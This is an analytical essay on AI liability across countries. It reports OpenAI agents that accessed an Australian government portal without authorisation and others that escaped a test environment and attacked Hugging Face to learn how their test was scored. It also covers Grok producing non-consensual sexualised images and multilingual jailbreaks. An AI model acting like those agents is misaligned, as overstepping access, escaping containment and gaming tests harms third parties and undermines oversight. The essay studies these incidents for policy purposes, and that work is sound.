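No Australian agency had detected the intrusion. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September. A claimant must first trace the harm to the product, and Australia, which has good cyber security agencies, could do so only because OpenAI told it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, it would almost certainly have paid nothing.

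### The apology

OpenAI apologised on 29 September for the breach and its response, and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already spoken to Albanese while both were in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October and described new internal measures against rogue agents.

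An Australian committee has little power over a witness who lives in California, so OpenAI presumably cooperated because it valued its business and reputation in Australia. A government with a smaller market might have received only the email.

Australia also had to improve its own security. Marles compared the site's defences to a fence that was not particularly high. Services Australia closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government ordered departments to urgently review their outdated computer systems.

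### Why a prosecution was difficult

When Albanese announced the breach, he said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, thought they should. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained why that would be hard. The relevant offence, unauthorised access to restricted data or modification of it, requires intention or knowledge. An agent is not a legal person, so in law it can have neither. Prosecutors would have to attribute intention or knowledge to the company, which is very difficult when nobody there directed or foresaw what the agent did. Marles had already told reporters that the access was unintended, which would have helped the defence.

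The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the inquiry. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the inquiry was to judge whether Australia's offences, penalties and enforcement were adequate, not whether OpenAI had committed a crime. On 10 November, after the review ended, a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. He did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Associated Press wrote the same day that it was unclear whether the access had broken any Australian law. The government has kept the full report secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

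American prosecutors would have had much the same problem, because the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also requires the accused to have acted intentionally or knowingly. The problem therefore came from hacking laws written for human intruders, and Australia would have faced it even if OpenAI were headquartered in Sydney.

Australia could also have sued under the same American statute, which lets victims claim for losses above $5,000 even when the computer is abroad, though they too have to show that the access was intentional. OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that an Australian court was a better place for the case, because the agent's records and the people who ran it were in the United States. But the loss was small, mainly staff time and the cost of moving the data, so even the certainty of paying for it would have given a company almost no reason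 to contain its agents better. To deter near misses like this, a government has to penalise the careless conduct as well as the damage.

### What the government promised

The review produced 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes Recommendation 3, which is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty and has no start date.

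Albanese also said that the government would write rapid notification into law and create an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. According to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026), companies would also have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, deal with major risks, allow independent assessment of their models, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. The duty to maintain controls during development matters most here because it could cover a model that the company never releases.

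A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to send its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that unless the law also required developers to check what their agents had been doing. Enforcement would also be difficult, because Australia would rarely know that a company had failed to report something. By Shavell's reasoning, if the regulator would discover one in twenty concealed breaches, the penalty must be about twenty times what the company gains by concealing a breach to deter concealment. Independent assessors could improve the chance of discovery if they were allowed to examine internal training and testing.

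Recommendation 4 is gentler. It would protect companies that disclose incidents, similar to Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with information that a hacked company gives them. Some tension with the plans for criminal law is hard to avoid. Almost everything Australia knew about the June access came from OpenAI, and a company that expects its disclosures to become evidence has a reason to disclose less.

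Those plans are in recommendation 8, which asks the Attorney-General's Department to explore criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation and a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit the offence if an AI model it developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Australia has had a similar offence since 2024 for companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials. The new offence would avoid the difficulty Hattie described, because the case would depend on the company's precautions and prosecutors would not have to prove what anyone intended.

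The argument would then be about which steps were reasonable. Walsh said that a developer could prevent such attacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet. OpenAI could reply that an agent doing internet research needs the internet, and that in June it had no experience of an agent behaving like this. The claim of inexperience would be much weaker for anything that happened after July. The offence is unlikely to cover the June access anyway, because Australian parliaments rarely make past conduct a crime.

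The new law should come in 2027, but the breach was not the only reason for it. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, Albanese had already promised to legislate national AI standards early in the new year. He made that promise, which included rules on data centres' electricity and water use, in July, before his government knew about the breach.

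The planned standards would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, but the government has yet to say how large the penalties will be. Like the European regulators that fined Clearview, the Australian regulator could reliably collect only from what a company owns or earns locally. That should be enough for OpenAI to take the standards seriously, and the company has said it will work with the government on the legislation. A developer with no Australian business would have much less to fear, although its agents could break into an Australian website just as easily. Controlling market access is therefore a weaker tool against accidents in development than against unsafe products, since a company can cause such an accident without entering the market.

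Australia may also hesitate to use that tool. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and that the country needed to attract the computing power used to train models. Domestic data centres would give the regulator something to inspect and seize. But a government competing for that investment has a reason to keep penalties low.

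### The American response to the Hugging Face break-in

About a month after the Medicare access, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company. They had concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution to their test, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. In its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

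OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the attack exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy. Laws that take effect when a company releases a product don't cover a model that escapes during testing, and both the United States and Australia have this gap.

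The two incidents count against the idea that OpenAI was careless only where foreigners would suffer. Its agents got out during development, and one victim was Australian and the other American. American victims can sue more easily in American courts, but that had not led OpenAI to contain the agents properly. Perhaps the company did not foresee the harm, and if so, no level of expected liability would have prompted the right precautions. Or it may have expected to pay little for this kind of accident anywhere.

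American authorities went to court sooner. Iowa filed its claim over OpenAI's testing of agents in October, and California sued on 16 November. California argues that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The state could sue without a new AI law, and it faces none of the cross-border obstacles to suing or collecting. The case was less than three weeks old in early December and may still fail.

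The lack of an Australian lawsuit does not show that Australia could not have sued. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, whereas the Medicare agent reached data that the government was content to publish. From outside, a government that chose not to spend years in court over a minor loss would look the same as one that had no effective remedy. Australia has also had less time than California, which sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. For Australia, 118 days after Albanese's announcement would be 20 January 2027.

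OpenAI has told dozens of third parties that its models acted against them, so a better comparison may be possible. If it warned foreign victims later than American ones with similar losses, that would be direct evidence of the unequal treatment we would expect if developers were offloading risk onto other countries. Without the dates of the other notices, the Medicare delay is not direct evidence of unequal treatment.

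## Are AI products launched first where remedies are weak?

Developers announce their launches, so launch order is easier to check than most of what they do. If they prefer to try new products on people who cannot win compensation from them, those products should reach Ghana before Germany. The best data cover only rich countries. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, measures how often Europeans had to wait for the 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026.

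The researchers recorded which models released in the US came to the EU and the UK later or not at all. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its models in the EU and 15% in the UK. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason, and attributed 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product. The 68 cases appear to be the EU and UK totals added together, so a model delayed or withheld in both would count twice.

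GovAI calls its explanations for the delays tentative, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame them for a delay. Data protection law seems to have been the main obstacle, especially the question of whether a company may train a model on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video met more obstacles than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and regulators could not yet enforce them. Delays became rarer over time, and from January to May 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in the EU or the UK.

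### Enforcement and launch dates

The EU and the UK have nearly the same data protection law but enforce it differently. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, uses Meta as the main example. In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts. The British regulator soon let Meta go ahead, and it resumed in the UK that September. In the EU, where national regulators read the law in contradictory ways, Meta waited until May 2025. Arnal blames the delay on how the EU applies the law, not on the law itself.

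Developers therefore respond to law when they choose where to launch, and they respond more to what regulators do than to the text of the law. This fits the earlier argument about enforcement capacity. But part of the EU's effect came from uncertainty, because a company that does not know what a regulator will allow may delay a launch that the regulator would have permitted.

Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Illinois lets people sue companies that scan their faces without consent, and the Texas attorney general sued Meta under a similar law in February 2022. That May, Meta switched off some of its face filters in both states. People in Illinois and Ohio speak the same language and earn about as much, so language and price cannot explain why Illinois lost the filters and Ohio did not.

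European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue for misusing personal data without showing that anyone was hurt, so delayed launches in Europe are little evidence of how a company responds to the risk of paying for physical injuries, such as those caused by bad medical advice. Americans can sue an American developer more easily than almost anyone else can, yet they usually get its new models first, which is a bigger problem for the idea that developers offload risk onto other countries.

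When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then the strongest model in the world, in March 2024, people in the EU had to wait 71 days to use it in Anthropic's web app. The app was already open in 95 countries, including India, so paying users in India had the model before anyone in France could subscribe. Risk offloading would predict that order, but Americans got the model on the same day as Indians. European software companies also got it that day, through the interface for building products on it. Anthropic apparently had no objection to Europeans using the model, only to running its own consumer service in the EU.

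### ChatGPT Go in India

In August 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in India before any other country. It cost 399 rupees a month, less than $5, when the standard plan cost $20. OpenAI launched it in Indonesia in September and in the United States in January 2026.

OpenAI seems to have launched ChatGPT Go in India first to win users there, although the dates alone would also fit a company trying a product where remedies are weak. Go mostly offered higher usage limits on a chatbot that was already free in most countries, so Indian subscribers were not testing an unfamiliar model. India was one of ChatGPT's largest markets, and few people there would pay $20 a month. OpenAI later gave Indian users a year of Go for free, which would help it win the market but makes very little sense as a way to avoid liability. It was also already defending ANI's lawsuit in Delhi. When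 OpenAI wanted to try advertising inside ChatGPT, a less familiar experiment, it started with users in the United States.

### Two studies in Nairobi

Kenya is a harder case because the product affected medical care. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda built AI Consult, which sends the clinician's notes to an OpenAI model during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but they make the final decision.

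*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda randomly assigned the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, though its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from, and found fewer errors where clinicians had the tool. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the reviewing physicians and took part in the analysis.

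The tool also ran in the background for clinicians who could not see it, so that the researchers could compare the two groups. One of those clinicians' patients, a young adult with chest pain, died after the tool had raised several red warnings. An infant in the group with the tool died early in the rollout, when red warnings did not always appear on the screen. Korom and colleagues judged that following the warnings might have prevented both deaths. They found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but they relied on only 12 safety reports.

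Patients had signed only Penda's general consent form, which covers follow-up calls and research on records without names. The ethics committee of Amref Health Africa, a health charity based in Kenya, decided that the study needed no separate consent because Penda was introducing the tool anyway and the researchers changed nothing about patients' care. Kenya's health ministry, its digital health agency, Nairobi County and the national research commission also approved the study. Clinicians gave written consent to answer an anonymous survey.

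A second study began in the same network four days after the first ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients got better.

| | OpenAI-funded study | Gates-funded trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Size | About 39,600 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
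| Patients' consent | General clinic form | Written form that mentioned AI |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Treatment failed for 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without |
| OpenAI's role | Funding, analysis and reporting | Computing credits and advice for Penda, none in the trial |

The difference in treatment failure was not statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the trial was too small to confirm a modest benefit or detect rare harms. The researchers estimated that detecting rare harms would require more than 100,000 patients.

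Both studies were subject to the same courts and used almost the same tool, but only one asked patients for written consent that mentioned AI. Kenya's weak remedies cannot explain that difference. A better explanation is that one group was evaluating a change a clinic had already decided to make, while the other was running a formal clinical trial with an independent safety board. Bilal Mateen, who led AI work at PATH, the trial's sponsor, had described AI as "potentially very risky technology" in vulnerable populations, according to GeekWire.

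Weak law may still have made both studies easier. Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit. But American law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, and American ethics committees can waive consent for low-risk research, so an American clinic might have received similar permission.

OpenAI had other reasons to work in Nairobi. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017 and had used an earlier version of AI Consult since February 2024, so it was ready for a study that few clinics anywhere could have run. Sub-Saharan Africa also has a severe shortage of physicians, with about 0.3 per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Academics with no product to sell have made similar choices. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice in two Nigerian clinics, where physicians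 also examined and treated every patient, which added a safeguard.

But OpenAI's expected liability in Nairobi was close to zero. Patients never saw the tool's screen, and the clinicians kept responsibility for treatment. Someone harmed by a wrong suggestion would probably not have known that AI was involved and would have had a claim mainly against Penda. There was therefore an incentive to take less care, but there is little sign that Penda or OpenAI acted on it. Penda had audited 100 responses from the earlier version and found none unsafe, and throughout the study it tracked how clinicians handled red warnings.

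EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* reports that by October 2026 OpenAI was offering verified medical professionals in the United States free access to a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. A critic could say that Kenyans bore the risk of research for a product that went to Americans. Drug companies have faced the same complaint, and India tightened its drug-trial rules partly because of it. The complaint is weaker here because Penda's patients kept any benefits of the tool, and many American doctors were already using AI at work by 2025.

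### Horizon 1000 and the cost of waiting

In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million programme that aims to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028. Staff will use the tools for patient intake, triage, referrals and medical information in local languages, according to GeekWire. The programme started in Rwanda, and HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) lists Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries.

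South Africa has independent courts and experienced injury lawyers, so it would be an odd choice for a company looking for weak remedies. Need and funding explain the list better. A developer would ordinarily avoid the cost of adapting a product for clinics that can pay little, but here a charity helps to cover it. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) notes that the programme came about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency. In September the foundation promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said this could not make up for governments' cuts to global health.

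In Rwanda in July, Bill Gates argued that bringing AI to Africa only after rich countries had benefited would widen health inequalities, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). The harm of late access is the main objection to strict rules, and Europeans raise it too. A commentary in Fortune (2025) complained that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had launched around the world but not in the EU or the UK. GovAI researcher John Lidiard said policymakers should take such delays into account when they design rules, according to Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*.

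The earlier chatbot example shows why the objection has merit. If each of the 10 million users valued the extra months of access at more than $2, users as a group would gain from the early launch despite its $20 million of harm. But the company earned only $1 million from launching early, so it would wait if it had to pay for all the harm. Full liability can delay useful products because a company pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. With no liability, though, the victims bear the losses while others benefit from the early launch.

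How much people lose from a delayed launch depends on the product. Europe's losses so far look modest. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time, the EU waited only for Claude 3 Opus, and Sora arrived within three months. A medical tool could matter far more where there are few doctors. But a year's delay to AI Consult would have left more errors in the care of Penda's patients uncorrected, though the trial found no significant difference in whether their treatment worked. One trial doesn't show whether other medical AI products are worth having early.

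### The restricted releases of 2026

Some of the strongest models of 2026 went first to mostly American users, the reverse of what we would expect if developers were offloading risk. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind only to users it had approved, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos. Mythos is very good at finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic wanted organisations that maintain important software to fix its weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, thinks this kind of release could become a norm for dangerous capabilities.

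Large American firms seem to have been chosen as the first users because they could be trusted and could fix programs that the whole world uses. A company trying to avoid lawsuits would not start with them, since they have their own lawyers.

However, late access did not necessarily make other countries safer. A hacking tool can harm people who have never used it, wherever the developer releases it. If attackers get a similar model, a hospital in Accra will face them without the same chance to repair its systems. Judged by launch dates alone, Ghana would look cautious even though it was exposed. Governments also influence which countries get access first. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns, which led to the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, may now restrict Europeans' access more than European regulation does.

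### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could extend GovAI's approach to every country where the companies operate and compare launch dates with the strength of civil courts. The World Justice Project, for example, scores countries on civil justice each year. The comparison might use this equation for product i in country c:

Delay(i, c) = a(i) + b × J(c) + d × J(c) × R(i) + controls

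Delay is the number of days from a product's first launch anywhere to its launch in the country, and a(i) allows for some products spreading more slowly than others. J is the country's civil justice score. R is 1 for a product that could injure people, such as a medical chatbot, and 0 for something like a cheaper subscription. The controls would cover the number of likely users, their incomes, the languages the product handles and how strictly the country enforces data protection law.

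The important number is d, which should be positive if developers are offloading risk, because strong courts would then delay dangerous products more than harmless ones. Countries with strong courts might also get products later for other reasons, such as slow paperwork, but b would capture any that affect all products alike. If d were close to zero in a large enough dataset, launch order would give the theory no support.

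Researchers would need more than one launch date per model to test whether products launch first where remedies are weak. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording when a company announces a model, offers access online and publishes the weights (the files needed to run it), and when particular groups start using it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, offered its Kimi K3 model online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. After that, anyone in any country with powerful enough computers could run it. Researchers would also need to record which features and safeguards each country received, because a company can launch everywhere on the same day and use geoblocking to vary the product by country.

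Countries with strong courts also tend to be rich, and statistical controls may not separate the effects of courts and wealth. Changes in the law would provide a cleaner test. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules make companies liable for injuries caused by defective software, including AI, without the victim having to prove negligence. The UK has no such rules. If new medical chatbots begin to launch later in the EU than in the UK, while cheaper subscriptions still launch in both at the same time, liability for injury would be a likely cause. Researchers could look for the same effect in poorer countries by checking whether Meta's launches in Kenya slowed, compared with those in Uganda and Tanzania, after Kenyan judges accepted cases against it.

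## Do developers build weaker safeguards where the law demands less?

Safeguards can vary between countries even when launch dates do not. A developer can switch a safeguard on only where the law requires it, release it in some countries months before others, or offer it everywhere in a version that works worse in Swahili than in English. A user in Nairobi may not be able to tell these apart, but only a safeguard that stops at a legal border is clear evidence that the developer is responding to law. Unfinished translation can delay a rollout, and a filter can fail in Swahili because its makers had little Swahili text to train it on.

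### Grok and pictures of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's public account posted the results. xAI ran both X and Grok. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that about half of a sample of 20,000 images the account generated between 25 December and 1 January showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a campaign group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

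| Government | Response in January 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Called in X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January | X had not replied a week later |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January, after X announced new safeguards |
| UK | Ofcom, the media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January | Ofcom welcomed X's changes and kept investigating |
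| California | Opened an investigation on 14 January and ordered X to stop on 16 January | The investigation continued |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Restored access on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove some tools |
| EU | Opened an investigation on 26 January | Still unresolved on 3 December |

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk’s Grok* (2026). They did not need a judgment that an American court would recognise. A block cuts the company off from every user in the country, which gives even a government with weak courts bargaining power. Japan is much richer, but its AI law carries no penalties.

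In a statement that DW quoted, X announced two restrictions on 14 January. It stopped Grok's account from editing photographs to put real people in bikinis or other revealing clothing, for all users. It also geoblocked the generation of such pictures on X "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported that the editing limit also depended on local law, but *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes it as worldwide, and X's wording supports that. So xAI tied only the geoblock to local law.

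Elon Musk, who controls the company, said that Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of each country or state, according to TechRadar's *It will refuse to produce anything illegal*. He used "the de facto standard in America" as the baseline for nudity involving imaginary adults and said that other regions would differ "on a country by country basis", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*.

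This is direct evidence that a frontier developer withholds a safeguard where no law demands it. But xAI also withheld it in the United States, its home country. Grok was still operating there on 19 January with little government intervention, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). xAI based its decision on whether the images were illegal. If it had been offloading risk, it would have considered whether victims could collect damages. Americans should then have had more protection than Ghanaians, but both had the same.

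A geoblock also restricts users by location, so it does little to protect victims from users elsewhere. A man in a country without a ban could still make a picture of a woman in Jakarta, and she would find it as hard as ever to sue xAI. The harm is common in countries where suing is hardest. Johnson reports in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* that a UN scientific panel found that up to one child per classroom in 11 countries of the Global South said someone had used AI to make sexually explicit deepfakes of them. That figure covers AI tools in general, not just xAI's.

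### What testers found afterwards

The images from Grok's public account did change. By 13 and 14 January, AI Forensics found minimal clothing in fewer than 10% of them. X had limited the account's image replies to paying subscribers on 9 January, and the sampling ended as X was announcing the geoblock, so the paywall probably explains more of the change than the geoblock does.

The restrictions did much less elsewhere. Kurtenbach reported that on 15 January the Associated Press could still edit images on X through a separate button, and could generate images of people in bikinis from a free account in California. WIRED used free accounts in both the UK and the US to remove clothing from photographs on Grok's website.

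Nine Reuters reporters in those two countries ran the largest of these tests. They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexual or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January (82%) and 29 of 43 at the end of the month (67%), according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The drop could be due to chance. The published totals don't separate the two countries, and none of the testers reported using an account in Indonesia or Malaysia, so the results can't show whether the geoblock worked there, where X had most reason to switch it on.

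The reporters also sent nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused all of them. OpenAI, Google and Meta faced the same American and British laws as xAI, so their much better safeguards cannot be due to differences in law. The gap between companies was far wider than any gap these tests found between countries.

xAI had also invested little in safety to begin with. Its safety team reportedly consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, Vergnolle notes. Large platforms must assess their own risks under the EU's Digital Services Act, and X had filed three annual reports without mentioning Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. Europe's strict law had therefore not produced better safeguards for Europeans before the scandal. In June, Social Media Today reported that WIRED had reviewed hundreds of public links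 to Grok's creations and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some of them made without the subject's consent.

### The EU's ban on "nudification"

The EU responded by amending its AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. Companies may not market such systems in the EU, and nobody may use them there. Legislators signed the amendment on 8 July 2026 (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*), and the ban began to apply on 2 December. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and individuals can also enforce the ban in court (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*).

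According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the ban also applies to general-purpose systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images. But the text reproduced in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) refers to "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities", so many of the images that Grok made for Reuters, with bikinis and humiliating poses but no nudity, may fall outside the ban. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

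NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban began. The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The only site that seemed to have gone operated under Estonian law. An EU authority can easily reach such a business, so this fits the idea that operators respond to their chance of having to pay, though it is only one site on one day. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament said Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

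The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta, which it can reach more easily, how they keep such apps off their services. Pressure on such companies may matter more than fines. MrDeepFakes, one of the biggest sites for deepfake pornography, blocked UK visitors in April 2024, after the British government proposed a law against making such images. It stayed open elsewhere until May 2025, when it closed, blaming a service provider that had stopped working with it.

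British regulators can do little about a site that leaves by geoblocking the UK. Griffiths (2026) explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom can begin the court process for restricting a site only while the site is breaking the rules, and a site that geoblocks the UK no longer is. Griffiths adds that collecting fines from sites with no British assets can be particularly hard. Geoblocking protects people in Britain from a site's British users but leaves everyone else as exposed as before, which is the pattern critics of AI developers fear. These operators have no reputation to protect, though, and OpenAI or Google would lose far more by doing the same.

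### Protections for teenagers

Chatbots' protections for minors are better evidence about the larger developers. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Character.AI (whose users talk to invented characters) have all added such protections since 2023. Most came after a lawsuit or a regulator's action, though this timing does not prove causation.

| Company | Protection | Where and when | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
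| OpenAI | Age question for users | Italy, April 2023 | The Italian privacy regulator's action against ChatGPT in March 2023 |
| Character.AI | Separate model for under-18s | Whole service, announced December 2024 | A Florida mother's lawsuit in October 2024 |
| OpenAI | Parental controls | All ChatGPT users, from 29 September 2025 | A Californian family's lawsuit in August 2025 |
| Google | Age estimation on YouTube | US from August 2025, after some other countries | No single clear trigger |
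| Meta | Parental controls for AI characters | Announced October 2025 for the US, UK, Canada and Australia | A US regulator's inquiry into chatbots in September 2025 |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Whole service, announced October 2025 | More lawsuits, and a Californian law on companion chatbots |
| Google and Meta | No YouTube, Instagram or Facebook accounts for under-16s | Australia, December 2025 | An Australian law passed in November 2024 |
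| OpenAI | Age prediction | Most countries in January 2026, EU later | The 2025 lawsuit and US inquiry |
| Meta | No AI characters for teenagers until a new version is ready | All countries, announced January 2026 | New Mexico's child safety lawsuit, which was nearing trial |

American lawsuits seem to have protected teenagers in other countries too. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. A week later the company announced parental controls, and within the month it launched them for parents abroad as well as in the United States. Character.AI also applied its restrictions for teenagers across its whole service, although the families who sued it were American.

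Companies applied Italy's age question and Australia's ban on accounts only in those countries. Both measures deter or exclude users, so companies have a commercial reason to limit them to countries that require them.

OpenAI postponed its age prediction safeguard in the EU, where the law is stricter, to deal with regional requirements. The system estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18 and, if so, applies stricter settings. A teenager in Ghana could therefore have had this protection before one in Germany. Strict law also delayed the releases in GovAI's data, but those were models rather than safeguards.

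Meta's plan for parental controls looks more like risk offloading, since it began with four rich countries that have strong courts, but revenue per user explains that choice at least as well as the law does. Meta planned the first version in English, and those four countries are among the most lucrative English-speaking markets. The list left out India, despite its many English speakers and enormous number of Meta users. It also left out Ireland and New Zealand, which are English-speaking countries with strong courts, although EU rules may account for Ireland's absence.

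Help for users in a crisis was also uneven. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT referred people with suicidal thoughts to a national helpline in the US, to Samaritans in the UK, and to an international directory elsewhere. The company had begun adding local resources in the US and Europe and planned to extend this to other markets. Finding reliable services in each country and rechecking them costs money, so developers have a reason to leave small markets until last.

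### When one country's rule reaches everyone

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, uses the term "Brussels effect" for the worldwide spread of European rules through companies' own decisions. In her account, it requires a market too valuable to abandon, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, consumers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is cheaper to make in one version for everybody.

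AI products only partly meet that last condition. A change to the model itself usually reaches all its users, as Anthropic's watermark did. But account rules, image buttons and age checks are separate from the model, and a developer can cheaply vary them by country. xAI, for example, geoblocked bikini pictures without building a new model.

Older online services have sometimes applied safeguards worldwide and sometimes limited them to places with stricter laws. In the summer of 2021, shortly before the UK began enforcing a code on children's data, Google said it would keep location history off for under-18s around the world. Instagram began making new accounts private by default for under-16s, and for under-18s in certain countries. The timing suggests that the British code helped children in countries without such a law. WhatsApp raised its minimum age to 16 in the EU in 2018, when new data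 protection rules took effect, but left it at 13 in most other places. In 2024 it lowered the EU minimum back to 13.

Rules that spread this way help people in countries with weak remedies, but they address the problems that Americans and Europeans have brought to court. A safeguard developed for a family in California may also work badly when a teenager writes in another language.

### Safety in languages with little data

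Early models were less safe outside the major languages. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, put the same harmful questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in several languages. Both gave unsafe answers about three times as often in languages with little training data as in languages with plenty. Developers have since replaced those models.

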